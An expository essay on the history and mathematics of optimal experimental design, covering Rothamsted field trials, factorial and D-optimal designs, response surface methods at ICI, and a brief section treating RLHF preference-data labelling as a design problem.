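# Why statistically optimal data collection designs are rarely adopted, and what that predicts for AI labs

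## What a designed experiment is and what "optimal" means

The design of experiments is the branch of statistics that deals with choosing in advance which measurements to take. Its modern form goes back to R. A. Fisher, who worked on crop trials at Rothamsted in England in the 1920s. In *The arrangement of field experiments* (1926), Fisher named two aims that experimenters of the time tended to confuse: making results more precise, and getting a valid estimate of how imprecise they still were. A good design serves both aims, and it usually takes fewer measurements than a plan made by habit to reach the same precision.

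Many experimenters nevertheless use one-factor-at-a-time experimentation, in which they change a single condition and hold all the others fixed. Seventy years after Fisher's paper, Gunst and McDonald (1996), in *The Importance of Outcome Dynamics, Simple Geometry and Pragmatic Statistical Arguments*, reported that such "common sense" strategies were still prevalent in industry. *Design of Experiments* (2024), an article in the Kirk-Othmer Encyclopedia of Chemical Technology, still argues against the method in its opening pages, which suggests that some of its readers use it.

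Optimal designs are meant to provide the same knowledge for less work, yet they often go unused. Knowing exactly what they offer helps explain why, because the benefit depends on conditions, some of which the user must meet.

### The basic vocabulary

A factor is a condition the experimenter sets, such as temperature, fertiliser or dose. Its levels are the settings the experimenter tries. A run is one trial at one combination of levels, and it ends in a measured response, such as the yield of a reaction or the weight of grain from a plot.

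Replication means running the same combination more than once. The scatter among the repeated runs shows how much results vary when nothing is deliberately changed. Measuring one sample twice can understate this variation, because two readings on the same sample often agree more closely than readings on two samples prepared separately.

Randomisation means letting chance decide the order of the runs, or which plot or patient gets which treatment. *Design of Experiments* gives the example of a cake mix baked at two oven temperatures. If the cook does all the baking at one temperature and then all of it at the other, a difference between the cakes might come from the temperature, or from a change in the batter, the humidity or the cook's technique in the meantime. A random order keeps those changes from lining up systematically with the temperature, but it takes longer because the oven has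 to heat up and cool down repeatedly.

Blocking deals with disturbances the experimenter can foresee. Suppose an experimenter wants to compare four types of tyre using four cars. If each car gets four tyres of a single type, the experimenter can't separate the effect of the tyre from the effects of the car and its driver. Putting one tyre of each type on every car makes each car a block, a set of roughly uniform conditions within which the comparison is fair.

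Two factors interact when the effect of one depends on the level of the other. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, a higher temperature makes a material last longer before it ruptures if it was prepared one way, but rupture sooner if it was prepared another way. A useful description of temperature's effect therefore has to specify the preparation.

### Eight runs against sixteen

Suppose a chemist wants to know how temperature, reaction time and catalyst dose affect yield, and plans to try each factor at a low and a high level. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations. In a factorial design, which varies several factors together, she would run all eight.

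To estimate the effect of temperature, she averages the four runs at high temperature, averages the four at low temperature, and subtracts. Each group of four contains two long reactions and two short ones, and two high doses and two low ones, so the other factors cancel out. If a single run has variance σ², a measure of its noise, then an average of four runs has variance σ²/4. When one independent quantity is subtracted from another, their variances add, so the estimated effect has variance σ²/4 + σ²/4 = σ²/2. She then regroups the same eight results by reaction time, and again by dose, to estimate those two effects with the same variance and no extra runs.

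In a one-factor-at-a-time experiment, she starts from a baseline with everything low, then raises the temperature alone, then the time alone, then the dose alone. To estimate each effect with variance σ²/2, she needs four runs at the baseline and four at each of the three changed settings, 16 in all. (Equal replication is usual, but six runs at the baseline and three at each changed setting would bring the total down to 15.) If she can make only eight runs, two per setting, each effect has variance σ², twice that of the factorial. With equal replication and *k* factors, one-factor-at-a-time needs (*k* + 1)/2 times as many runs as the factorial for the same variance, so five factors take 96 runs instead of 32.

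Textbooks define "effect" differently. The glossary in the handbook that includes *What are the uses of DOE?*, from the US standards institute NIST, defines it as half the difference between the averages. Under that definition, the variance falls from σ²/2 to σ²/8 for both plans, which does not change the comparison between them.

The saving comes from using each run in more than one comparison. Yates (1935), in *Complex Experiments*, observed that when a trial combines two sets of treatments, each plot is "used twice over" because it enters both comparisons. Each run in the chemist's plan is used three times, whereas in the one-factor-at-a-time plan she can use the runs at raised temperature only to estimate the effect of temperature.

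They also prevent her from detecting interactions, since she never raises two factors together. Yates worked through a trial of nitrogen and potash on peas, with six replicates of each treatment. The total yields were 317.3 with neither fertiliser, 365.1 with nitrogen alone, 307.5 with potash alone and 327.1 with both. A one-factor-at-a-time experimenter would have only the first three totals. In those, nitrogen adds 47.8 and potash takes away 9.8, so simple addition predicts 355.3 for the two together. The actual total was 28.2 lower, and nitrogen added only 19.6 when potash was present. An error estimate is needed to judge whether the gap is larger than uneven soil would produce.

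An experimenter who misses an interaction can stop at the wrong settings. In *Trimming the FAT out of Experimental Methods*, a primer from the software company Stat-Ease, Anderson imagines an experimenter who tries nine levels of factor A, fixes A at the best one, then tries nine levels of factor B. After 18 runs he has reached a response of about 82 and believes it is the peak. The true peak is about 94, at a combination he never tried. Anderson chose the surface to make the point, and his employer sells the alternative to this one-factor-at-a-time method, so the example shows that the failure can happen but not how often it does.

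Yates claimed that factorial designs are efficient provided that the errors per plot do not rise much when the trial includes more treatments. He also conceded that if varieties respond differently to fertiliser, a combined trial measures the response of the variety finally chosen less accurately than a trial devoted to that variety would. He thought the loss of accuracy was worth accepting to avoid being misled. This seems reasonable when nobody yet knows which variety will do best, but an experimenter who already knows has less to gain from a combined trial.

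### The information matrix

The chemist's eight runs were easy to judge because everything balanced. Judging an arbitrary plan takes a model. The simplest for her case is

y = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + β₃x₃ + ε,

where y is the yield, each x is −1 at the low level of a factor and +1 at the high level, the βs are unknown coefficients and ε is noise. Statisticians call this a linear model because it adds up unknown coefficients multiplied by known quantities. A product such as x₁x₂ (for an interaction) or a square such as x₁² (for curvature) can join the sum and the model is still linear in this sense.

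The plan can be written as a table X, with one row for each run and one column for each coefficient. Multiplying the transpose of X by X gives a square matrix, X′X, called the information matrix. When the runs are independent and the noise has the same variance σ² in each, the variances and covariances of the least-squares estimates are the entries of σ²(X′X)⁻¹. X′X doesn't depend on the results, so the experimenter can calculate how precise an experiment will be, up to the factor σ², before running it. This makes it possible to compare plans and look for an optimal one before collecting any data.

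For the eight-run factorial, X′X has 8 in each diagonal entry and 0 elsewhere. The zeros make the estimates uncorrelated, and each coefficient has variance σ²/8. Going from low to high moves x by two units, so the effect is twice the coefficient. Its variance is therefore four times as large, which gives σ²/2, as before.

### D-optimality and G-optimality

Finding the plan with the "most information" requires a rule for ranking matrices. The best-known rule is D-optimality, which picks the plan with the largest determinant of X′X. The joint uncertainty about all the coefficients forms an ellipsoid, whose volume shrinks as the determinant grows. For the model above, the factorial has a determinant of 8⁴ = 4,096, while a one-factor-at-a-time plan that also uses eight runs has a determinant of 1,024. No eight-run plan with settings between −1 and +1 can exceed 4,096, so the old factorial is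 already D-optimal for this model.

One alternative rule, A-optimality, minimises the sum of the coefficients' variances. *The OPTEX Procedure*, SAS's software documentation, notes that the resulting design depends on how the user codes the factors. D-optimality is popular partly because its choice of design does not depend on this coding.

Once the chemist has fitted the model, she can predict the mean yield at any setting **x**, and the variance of that prediction is σ²**x**′(X′X)⁻¹**x**. A G-optimal plan minimizes the largest of these variances over all settings of interest. With the factorial, the largest variance is σ²/2, which occurs at every corner of the cube. With eight one-factor-at-a-time runs, it is 3.5σ², seven times as much, and occurs at the corner where all three factors are high. Those runs never test that combination, but she would pick it if each change looked helpful by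 itself.

One rule concerns coefficients and the other predictions, yet Kiefer and Wolfowitz (1960) proved in *The Equivalence of Two Extremum Problems* that they agree for approximate designs. An approximate design gives the share of runs at each setting, without requiring the shares to work out to whole numbers of runs. The shares that maximise the determinant are exactly those that minimise the worst prediction variance. At the optimum, that worst variance equals σ² times the number of coefficients divided by the number of runs. For the chemist's four coefficients and eight runs, this is σ²/2, which the factorial achieves exactly.

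The theorem makes it easier to check whether a plan is optimal. Proving directly that no other plan has a larger determinant can be difficult, but one can compute the plan's largest prediction variance and see whether it equals the theoretical value. Müller (2009), in *Towards an Equivalence Theorem for Computer Simulation Experiments*, credits the theorem with allowing such quick checks and leading to efficient algorithms for constructing designs.

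D-optimality and G-optimality can disagree when the number of runs at each point must be whole, as Kiefer and Wolfowitz noted. Suppose an experimenter has five runs to fit a straight line between x = −1 and x = +1. Ideally, half the runs would go at each end, but five runs can't be split evenly. The D-optimal design puts three at one end and two at the other, with a determinant of 24. Putting two at each end and one in the middle gives a determinant of 20, but its worst prediction variance is 0.45σ² rather than 0.5σ², so it is better by G-optimality. Such discrepancies shrink as the number of runs grows.

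Unequal noise is a more serious problem because the theorem assumes that every run has the same error variance. Wong (1995) showed in *On the equivalence of D and G-optimal designs in heteroscedastic models* that when the variance differs between settings, the two criteria coincide only under very strict conditions.

"Optimal" therefore means best by a stated criterion, for a stated model, over a stated range of settings. A plan that is optimal for one model can be poor for another.

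### What each family of designs asks of its user

Practitioners choose among three broad families, which differ a good deal in how much they demand.

Factorial designs require the least from the user, who picks the factors and two or more levels for each, then runs the combinations. The analysis can be as simple as subtracting averages. If there are too many combinations, the user can run a selected subset, called a fractional factorial. For example, five factors at two levels each have 32 combinations, but a suitable set of 16 is enough to estimate every main effect and two-factor interaction separately, if the user assumes that interactions among three or more factors are negligible. Published tables list such subsets, so users don't need to derive them.

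Response surface methods are more demanding because they are used to find the best operating conditions, usually in stages. Penn State's course notes, *A Quick History of the Design of Experiments (DOE)*, trace them to a 1951 paper by George Box and K. B. Wilson and to the chemical and process industries. The experimenter runs a small design, fits a simple curve to the results, moves towards better conditions and repeats. Once curvature matters, each factor needs at least three levels and the model needs squared terms. *Design of Experiments* suggests stages of 8 to 20 runs, with no more than a fifth of the research budget spent on any one experiment. The method suits work with quick results much better than it suits a crop that takes a year. It also assumes a smooth response, and NIST warns that the fitted polynomials are likely to miss a sharp drop. Someone also has to interpret each fitted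 surface and decide where to go next, which takes judgement and can't be looked up in a table.

To compute an optimal design, the user specifies the model, the possible settings and the number of runs, and software searches for the plan that scores best on a criterion such as D-optimality. This is valuable when some combinations of settings are dangerous, impossible or pointless, because standard plans are built for a symmetrical region. A computed plan can also be much smaller than a full factorial. With two factors at three levels and two at two levels, the full factorial has 36 runs, while the encyclopedia gives a D-optimal design that estimates all main effects and two-factor interactions in 20.

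That model has exactly 20 coefficients, so a 20-run design saves runs but leaves none for measuring the noise or checking whether the model is wrong. A careful user would add some runs, but would need to know why they were necessary. The choice of criterion is less of a worry, because D-optimal designs tend to be nearly optimal by several other criteria too, according to NCSS's software manual *D-Optimal Designs*. The computer does the arithmetic, but the user still has to choose the model, largely without help, and that takes knowledge of the chemistry.

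### Preference data as a design problem

Developers of language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, face a similar choice about what to measure. They want a model whose answers people find good, but nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. Instead, they show a person or another model two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. Records of these judgements are called preference data. Developers use them to train a reward model, which scores answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

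Each comparison corresponds to a run, with the prompt and the two answers as the setting and the judgement as the response. Judgements take time or money, and there are far more possible comparisons than anyone could have labelled. Some would add very little information, such as those where one answer is plainly nonsense and the verdict is known in advance. If every pair differs mainly in length, we learn from the labels how people feel about length and hardly anything about accuracy. Choosing which comparisons to have labelled is therefore the same problem the chemist faces in choosing which reactions to run.

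The baseline is random selection of the items to label. Preference-data design instead chooses them by a statistical criterion, and it is called active selection when the choice also depends on what the model has learned from earlier labels. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) describes an algorithm for reinforcement learning in general that gathers a batch of paired behaviours and uses optimal design to send only the informative pairs to the judge. It performed about as well as a version without this selection step and needed significantly fewer judgements. The result does not automatically carry over to language models, where the answers are text and the reward model is a large neural network. The paper also notes that training on a ready-made set of comparisons only shifts the problem of choosing well to whoever collected the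 set.

### What counts as adoption

An organisation has adopted a method when it uses the method routinely for ordinary experiments, without someone having to argue for it each time. Published algorithms and successful pilots do not count as adoption. They are much easier to find in the literature than routine use, so counting papers will make a method look more widespread than it is. Adoption does not require understanding the method, so a technician who follows a printed factorial plan every week has adopted factorial design even if she could not derive it.

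Whether a design counts as adopted also depends on whose practice is considered. In 1935 Yates reported that Rothamsted had used factorial designs extensively since Fisher recommended them in 1926, and that other places had used them less. The designs had therefore been adopted at one station but not fully across the field.

Yates also wrote, of this reluctance, that a "sort of vested interest" tends to grow up around an experimental method and that people then defend the method on illogical grounds. But he had just pointed out that the effort worth spending on a technique depends on how much experimental work of that kind there will be. Agricultural trials were so common and so persistent that research into better designs was worthwhile. By the same reasoning, a laboratory that runs three experiments a year may be right not to make the effort.

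## Agriculture: designs spread through the stations that ran the trials

Rothamsted ran enough trials to justify the effort. John Bennet Lawes, a fertiliser manufacturer, founded the station on his own estate in 1843. By the end of the First World War it held decades of crop and weather records and had a growing programme of annual experiments. In October 1919 the director, John Russell, gave Fisher a temporary post, at first to find out whether statistics could get more out of the old records. *The emergence of modern statistics in agricultural science* (Parolini, 2014) uses the station's archives to trace what happened next. Fisher's post became permanent in 1920 and came with a tiny department. He never had more than two assistant statisticians at once, plus a few "human computers", mostly women without degrees, who did the arithmetic.

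Within a decade these few people had a say in every new field trial at Rothamsted. This was possible because one institution employed the statisticians, controlled the land and did the calculations. Once the station had settled on a design, nobody had to argue for it again.

### From a potato trial to standing procedure

Fisher began with trials that other people had laid out. In 1922 the ecologist Thomas Eden grew twelve potato varieties under six manuring treatments. Fisher and his assistant Winifred Mackenzie split the total variation in yield into four parts: variety, manure, differences between varieties in their response to manure, and differences between plots treated alike. In this method, the analysis of variance, the last part is the standard for judging the others. Fisher mistakenly used a single pooled figure for error in this first analysis. The trial had two sizes of error,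 because Eden had divided each variety's plot among the potash treatments, and neighbouring pieces of one plot usually differ less than separate plots do. Senn (2022) notes in *The rule of three* that Fisher had corrected this by 1925.

This work produced two layouts. A randomised complete block design divides the field into blocks, each containing one plot of every treatment in random order. A Latin square controls for soil differences in two directions. With five treatments, it has five rows and five columns, and each treatment appears once in every row and once in every column. The number of replicates must therefore equal the number of treatments. This is convenient for five fertilisers, but twenty varieties would require 400 plots.

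The layouts became routine through the Field Plots Committee, which Rothamsted set up in 1924. Its members were the director, the scientists in charge of the field experiments, the farm manager, Fisher and his assistants. In 1925 the committee took up a proposal to re-examine all the station's designs "in the light of Mr Fisher's methods". A year later it decided that proposals for experiments could go to its secretary, for consultation with Fisher, before a meeting. Parolini found that from the second half of the 1920s the committee planned each year's trials using only randomised blocks and Latin squares. It left the long-term experiments unchanged because changing them would have broken the series.

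Factorial trials met resistance from Russell, the station's director, who held in 1926 that an agricultural experiment should above all be simple. Fisher argued that same year for testing several factors in one trial, and his view prevailed. Yates joined the statistics department in 1931, took it over in 1933 and spent the next few years extending the factorial designs and working out how to analyse them. In 1936 he added designs with incomplete blocks, which are too small to hold every treatment.

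### New drills, new ledgers and a quarrel over paths

A randomised trial is awkward to run because workers have to put the right fertiliser on many small plots that follow no visible pattern, then keep each plot's harvest separate. Rothamsted tested new seed drills and ways of spreading manure. It bought a small threshing machine for the cereal plots, and workers tied each plot's crop in a cloth so no grain would be lost on the way to the farm. They weighed root crops in the field with a portable scale. The field superintendent kept "white books" with the plan, instructions and dates of every experiment, and a harvest book of yields that went to the statisticians. In 1927 the station transferred its older records to their department.

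The designs also required a lot of arithmetic. Before Fisher arrived, the station probably had no calculating machine. He acquired a Millionaire, an expensive motor-driven model that multiplied directly instead of by repeated addition. Even so, the most complex designs took weeks or months to analyse, and since crops ripen together, the results all arrived at the same time of year. *In pursuit of a science of agriculture* (Parolini, 2015) reports that the department analysed eight plots in 1925 and more than 6,500 in 1933, some of them from outside centres. Because the department did the analysis, an experimenter at Rothamsted could use a design he could not have analysed himself. After the Second World War, the department extended this service to researchers in agriculture and biology generally.

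The farm staff lost some of their freedom to decide how to do the work. In 1933 the Field Plots Committee, at Yates's suggestion, ordered strips cut out between sections of the Broadbalk wheat field before harvest. The farm manager, Henry Miller, ignored the order because the crop was ripening fast and he thought the job too slow and too expensive. The head of the physics department rebuked him on the director's behalf, saying that if a manager could overrule the committee over cost, nobody could be sure that any experiment had followed its plan. The statisticians had no power over Miller, so they needed a director who would back them.

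Scientists and farm staff put up with all this because the results were more precise. The station reported in 1929 that its field experiments were accurate to between two and four per cent, while traditional ones rarely did better than ten per cent. It also estimated that a five per cent change in gross yield could decide whether a farmer made a profit, so the older trials were too imprecise for some of the most important questions. These are Rothamsted's own figures, and the design was only partly responsible for the improvement, because the new trials also used more replicated plots. The extra plots made the trials more expensive, and in 1937 the station had to limit the number of plots in its annual experiments.

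Agricultural researchers had good reasons to plan trials carefully. A crop gives one result a year, so a badly planned trial wastes a season, while better planning takes only a few extra days in winter. Soil and weather vary so much that a careless comparison can easily mislead. Much of the money came from governments, research councils and other bodies that expected advice useful to many farms, so a better answer was valuable to more people than those who ran the trial.

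### Gosset's case for orderly plots

W. S. Gosset, a chemist and brewer at Guinness who published as "Student", was the best-informed opponent of randomisation. He had helped found small-sample statistics and was otherwise Fisher's ally. He preferred systematic layouts, especially the half-drill strip method devised by the maltster Edwin Beaven. A worker partitions the seed box of an ordinary drill so that it sows two varieties side by side, in strips that run AB BA AB BA across the field.

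If fertility falls steadily from left to right, the order ABAB gives variety A the better soil in each pair. ABBA cancels the slope, because A's positions (1 and 4) and B's positions (2 and 3) both add up to five. A random draw could produce AABB, which is worse than either. Gosset therefore argued that balanced layouts were more accurate. He also thought that with a regular pattern, workers made fewer mistakes and observers could pick out a particular strain more easily.

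Fisher accepted that a balanced layout might reduce the real errors, but he objected that the experimenter would not know by how much. The usual error estimate comes from the scatter among plots with the same treatment. In a balanced layout, the slope in fertility still adds to that scatter but no longer affects the difference between treatments, so the estimate is too high. Other regular patterns make it too low. *Fisher's Ideas and the Design of Field Experiments in Agronomy* (Piepho, 2026) describes an early test by Olof Tedin, who worked closely with Fisher. Tedin laid different Latin squares over yields from fields where every plot had received the same treatment. Squares that placed plots of the same treatment a chess knight's move apart gave more precise comparisons, as expected, but led the analyst to overestimate the error. Diagonal squares gave less precise comparisons and led the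 analyst to underestimate it.

Gosset knew of the theoretical objection and didn't think it serious in practice. Piepho, Malik and Williams (2026) re-examined it in *An empirical comparison of systematic and randomized field experimental designs*, using 500 wheat plots that Rothamsted had harvested under uniform treatment before the First World War. They assigned five imaginary treatments to stretches of 20 plots under various designs and counted how often the analysis reported a difference, which was always a false positive because the treatments did not exist. Randomised designs produced false positives at about the rate they should, whereas systematic ones risked a biased estimate of error. They also tested a compromise design, drawn at random from 993 arrangements in which every treatment had the same average position along the row. Its error estimates held up well, so an experimenter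 can have much of Gosset's balance without giving up Fisher's test. Fisher himself seems to have leaned this way. In 1952 he told the statistician L. J. Savage that if he happened to draw a knight's-move square at random, he would probably draw again.

The argument matters less when an organisation repeats a trial in many places. Yates pointed out that the variation in a variety's advantage between sites and years can then give a valid estimate of error, even if each layout is systematic. The National Institute of Agricultural Botany in Cambridge, which tested crop varieties, kept to systematic layouts through the first half of the century. It could not afford randomised trials all over the country, and its researchers wanted plots that farmers could judge by eye. Beaven, who sat on its council, thought that the statistician made "a good servant but a bad master". The choice was defensible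 for an institute whose work depended on convincing farmers, though it made the errors of each trial hard to state.

### Visitors, textbooks and consultants

More than fifty people came to work in Fisher's department between 1922 and 1933, many of them from institutions that ran their own trials. B. Balmukand, from the agricultural college at Lyallpur in British India, stayed from October 1927 to July 1928. R. J. Kalamkar of Nagpur University stayed from September 1929 to April 1932, and researchers from Coimbatore, Bombay and Indore had followed by 1933. F. R. Immer of the US Department of Agriculture spent the winter of 1930–31 in the department on a Rockefeller fellowship. Others came from Winnipeg, Melbourne, Uganda, Ceylon and the Gold Coast. Research councils, companies and foundations supported many of these stays. Not every visitor adopted the methods, however, and the American botanist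 Edgar Anderson did not use them after he went home.

Rothamsted's own staff also moved to other institutions. Eden was at the Tea Research Institute in Ceylon by 1932, and the plant physiologist Ernest Maskell, who had helped test the new layouts, went to a cotton station in Trinidad. Both wrote simplified guides for fellow experimenters. In January 1934, Fisher was corresponding with George Snedecor of Iowa State College about the analysis of variance. William Cochran, who worked under Yates in the 1930s, later moved to Iowa State. In 1950 he and Gertrude Cox published *Experimental Designs*, which drew on their years of advising agronomists and biologists.

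People who never met a statistician could learn the methods from books. Fisher's *Statistical Methods for Research Workers* (1925) included tables for a few fixed probabilities, so a reader could test a result by looking up one number. Its English edition had sold 36,000 copies by 1963, and *The Design of Experiments* (1935) had sold 32,500. By the 1930s agricultural institutions in the Netherlands and its colonies were using the Rothamsted methods too.

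### Where the spread stopped

The randomised complete block design spread furthest. Brewer (1977), in *Beyond the randomized complete block*, called it by far the most common technique in Caribbean field experiments. In volumes 93 to 95 of the *Agronomy Journal*, from the early 2000s, 96.7 per cent of the field experiments used it. Van Es (2017), in *Position-Balanced Designs Reduce Negative Effects of Randomization in Field Experiments*, reported that agricultural scientists still mostly used it. *A comparison of experimental designs for cultivar evaluations* reports that it is also the most popular design in South African variety trials, although the literature widely recommends designs that block in two directions. Piepho writes that most official variety trials in Europe also use complete blocks. Agriculture thus adopted Fisher's basic principles almost completely, but most of the later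 refinements only in part.

Complete blocks work badly when there are many varieties, because a block of fifty plots covers so much ground that the soil may differ from one end to the other. With incomplete blocks, the experimenter can split each replicate of fifty varieties into, say, ten blocks of five, arranged so that any two varieties share a block at most once. Varieties that land in good blocks then have an advantage, so the plain averages are no longer comparable. The analyst has to estimate how good each block was, using the varieties it shares with other blocks, and adjust every average accordingly.

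For a long time, the calculation these designs required was an obstacle. Torrie, Shands and Leith (1943), in *Efficiency studies of types of design with small grain yield trials*, compared lattice designs, a type of incomplete block design, with complete blocks in 22 trials. Lattices were 9 per cent more precise on average, but only if the analyst also used the information in the differences between blocks, which took further calculation. Without that step they were 8 per cent less precise, so a station with desk calculators and no statistician could do the extra work of laying out a lattice and get less precise results than with complete blocks.

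Computers removed most of that burden, and the gains in large trials were substantial. Patterson and Hunter (1983), in *The efficiency of incomplete block designs in National List and Recommended List*, examined 244 British cereal trials grown since 1975. Lattice designs had reduced the variance of the differences between varieties by 30 per cent on average, and they helped most in trials with more than 50 varieties. A station using complete blocks would need about 43 per cent more plots to get the same precision (1/0.7 ≈ 1.43).

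More sophisticated designs do not always add to this. Hoefler, González-Barrios and colleagues (2020), in *Do Spatial Designs Outperform Classic Experimental Designs?*, simulated trials using real wheat yields and a real map of soil variation. They measured the correlation between the varieties' estimated and true merit. Their comparison included alpha-lattices, which are a flexible type of incomplete block design, and spatial designs, for which a computer searches for the best layout under an assumed pattern of similarity between neighbouring plots. They did not simulate ordinary complete blocks, so the baseline here is complete randomisation without blocks. The table gives results for a trait largely obscured by soil and other noise, analysed without spatial correction.

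| Trial | No blocks | Alpha-lattice | Spatial design, true soil pattern known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 varieties, small plots, rankings similar across sites | 0.676 | 0.679 | 0.673 |
| 200 varieties, large plots, rankings similar across sites | 0.686 | 0.727 | 0.644 |
| 200 varieties, large plots, rankings differ across sites | 0.552 | 0.559 | 0.549 |

The alpha-lattice made a clear difference in only one of these three cases. The spatial design did worse than using no blocks in all three, even though the simulation gave it soil information that no experimenter would have in advance. An agronomist comparing six fertilisers already has short blocks and probably loses little by keeping them complete, which may explain much of the 96.7 per cent.

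Organisations that test varieties at many sites have another reason not to worry about layout. Piepho gives a formula, which goes back to Fisher's reasoning, for half the variance of the difference between two varieties' averages:

V = F/m + S/n + I/(mn) + E/(mnr)

Here *m* is the number of farms, *n* the number of seasons and *r* the number of replicates in each trial. F, S and I measure how much the varieties' relative performance shifts between farms, between seasons and between particular combinations of the two. E is the plot error, the only term that better blocking can reduce. Suppose F, S and I are each 1 and E is 4, with ten farms, two seasons and three replicates. V is then 0.717. Cutting the plot error by 30 per cent lowers V to 0.697, while adding a third season lowers it to 0.511. With these numbers, a trials office would be right to pay for a third season before paying for a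 better layout.

Plant breeders, who often have hundreds of new lines and very little seed of each, have been more willing to change. Many now use partially replicated designs. With 1,000 lines at five sites, a breeder can plant every line once at each site and duplicate a different 200 at each, so that every line gets six plots. Hoefler and colleagues found that such trials estimated each line's merit less accurately than fully replicated ones, but usually led to more genetic progress when the breeder used the saved plots to test more lines. Breeders adopted a complicated design that served their aim of finding better lines. Software has also made several kinds of layout easy to produce. The trial-planning part of *PbAT*, a decision-support platform for crop improvement, offers complete blocks, alpha-lattices and augmented designs (which replicate only the standard varieties).

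Some experimenters keep using layouts that aren't fully randomized, for reasons that software doesn't address. Piepho has come across trial networks that plant the first replicate in the same order at every site so that the plots are easier to show to visitors, and he finds it hard to talk experimenters out of this. Systematic layouts also remain common in experiments on working farms, where they reduce the risk of applying a treatment to the wrong plot.

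Coordination between countries may offer the largest remaining gains. Breeders in Europe typically submit a new variety to one national office, and once it is on that country's list they can sell it in others, where official testing starts almost from scratch. Piepho and a colleague calculated that analysing German and Polish maize trials together would make comparisons between varieties much more precise without changing any field layouts. They also calculated that testing every variety in both countries would increase precision further with the same total number of plots. Two national systems would have to agree to such a change, whereas at Rothamsted one committee could have ordered it.

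## Chemical industry: response surface methods and the staff they need

A chemist usually gets the result of a run within days, sometimes hours, while an agronomist waits a season. Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), a large British manufacturer, overlooked this difference, according to Box (1999) in *Statistics as a Catalyst to Learning by Scientific Method Part II*. When Box joined ICI in 1948 and suggested using designed experiments to improve its processes, the chemists and engineers derided the idea and told him that they had already tried it and it didn't work.

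ICI's staff took a designed experiment to mean one enormous factorial, planned in advance, that tested every factor anyone thought important at several levels across its whole range. Six factors at three levels each would take 729 runs. The staff had begun a few such experiments, which soon petered out. After a few runs they could see that they needed much higher temperatures and pressures, that some factors did not matter, and that they had left out important ones. They had committed to all the runs when they knew least about the process.

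Box concluded that they were right to refuse. They thought that using statistics meant giving up quick results and the freedom to plan each run based on the last. Box told this story fifty years later, as co-inventor of the remedy, so he may have made it neater than it was. But the story fits the difference in timing, since Rothamsted lost little by fixing a whole trial in advance.

Box had studied chemistry and taught himself statistics in the army during the war, mostly from the work of Fisher and his followers. At ICI he could work on whatever he pleased, according to a biography from INFORMS, the US society for operations research. He joined several teams that were developing processes, watched them work and looked for ways to help them improve. He worked most closely with K. B. Wilson, a chemist with considerable experience in process development. Their 1951 paper, *On the Experimental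 Attainment of Optimum Conditions*, introduced response surface methods.

### From a slope to a peak

NIST's *Optimization Designs* uses the picture of a mountain to explain why response surface methods have two stages. Far from the top, a plain slope describes the ground well enough, but near the top the experimenter needs a curve. A slope has few coefficients, so the experimenter can estimate it with little data and save most of the runs for later.

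Suppose the chemist from the earlier example now has only temperature and time to set, and her process runs at 150 °C for 60 minutes. She runs a small factorial around that point, moving the temperature by 10 °C and the time by 10 minutes in each direction. The yields are 54 per cent with both low, 61 with only the temperature high, 58 with only the time high and 63 with both high. Three runs at the centre give 58, 59 and 60. They average the same as the four corners, so she sees no sign of curvature, and their scatter suggests noise with a standard deviation of about one point. She fits the plane

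ŷ = 59 + 3x₁ + 1.5x₂,

where x₁ and x₂ are the distances from the centre in units of 10 °C and 10 minutes.

Next she follows the steepest ascent, the direction in which the predicted yield rises fastest. *Chapter 11. Supplemental Text Material*, a textbook supplement, derives this direction by finding the highest prediction among all points at the same distance *r* from the centre. Setting the derivatives of b₀ + Σbᵢxᵢ − λ(Σxᵢ² − r²) to zero gives xᵢ = bᵢ/2λ, so each factor should change in proportion to its coefficient. For this plane, that means 5 minutes for every 10 °C. She makes single runs along the line until the yield stops rising.

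| Temperature (°C) | Time (minutes) | Yield (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 60 | 59 (average of three) |
| 160 | 65 | 63 |
| 170 | 70 | 66 |
| 180 | 75 | 69 |
| 190 | 80 | 68 |

She goes back to 180 °C and 75 minutes and runs a new factorial around that point. The corners average 66 and three centre runs average 69. If the surface were a plane, the two averages would be equal, but they differ by about four standard errors, so the surface must be curved. To estimate the curve, she adds four "star" points, two on each factor's axis, 1.41 units from the centre.

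The corners, the centre and the star together make a central composite design. *Response Surface Methodology* (Myers, Khuri and Carter, 1986) found that people used it more than any other response surface design. The paper also pointed out that the star is a one-factor-at-a-time experiment. Adding the star to a factorial makes it possible to estimate the squared terms with few extra runs. A quadratic in five factors has 21 coefficients, and a full factorial at three levels would take 243 runs to estimate them. A composite design with 16 corners, 10 star points and a centre has only 27 distinct settings.

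Suppose the chemist's fitted quadratic is

ŷ = 69 + z₁ + 1.5z₂ − 2z₁² − z₂² + z₁z₂,

with z₁ and z₂ measured from the new centre in the same units as before. Both slopes are zero at z₁ = 0.5 and z₂ = 1, so the predicted peak is a yield of 70 per cent at 185 °C and 85 minutes. She has made 22 runs. The first 11 raised the yield from 59 to 69, while the other 11 added one predicted point, which she still has to confirm. But they also showed her how flat the top is. If she stops the reaction after 75 minutes she can still expect 69.1 per cent, so a plant could save ten minutes a batch for less than a point of yield.

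Box reported a similar pattern in actual experiments with paper helicopters. One fractional factorial design followed by steepest ascent raised the flight time from 2.23 to 3.47 seconds in 21 runs. Box and Liu (1998) continued the work in *Product Design with Response Surface Methods* and reached almost twice the original time. Box noted that each improvement took more effort than the last, and that a manufacturer might well pause after the first 21 runs until competitors caught up.

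The arithmetic is easy, but no formula settles several of the choices, including the unit for each factor. If the chemist had counted temperature in units of 20 °C, its coefficient would have been 6, and the same calculation would have given an increase of 8 °C for each extra minute instead of 2 °C. She also has to decide when to stop climbing and whether to add a new factor. Box wanted people who knew the chemistry to make these decisions after seeing each set of results, which is partly why he distrusted computed optimal designs, whose users must state the model at the start.

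### Experimenting while the plant runs

The best settings in a laboratory are seldom quite the best in a full-size plant. Repeating the chemist's study in the plant would mean making large amounts of product at poor settings, some of it unsaleable. Box (1957), in *Evolutionary Operation*, proposed a gentler scheme of the same name, arguing that a process should generate information on how to improve the product as well as the product itself. He proposed it partly because technical staff were scarce, and the plant's own workers could run it during normal production.

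Box (1990), in *Quality Improvement*, gave the example of temperature and flow rate. The operators vary both slightly around the best settings known so far, in a factorial pattern that usually includes the centre. One pass through the five settings is a cycle, which they repeat while keeping a running average for each setting. When the averages differ clearly, the plant adopts a better setting as its new centre and starts a new phase.

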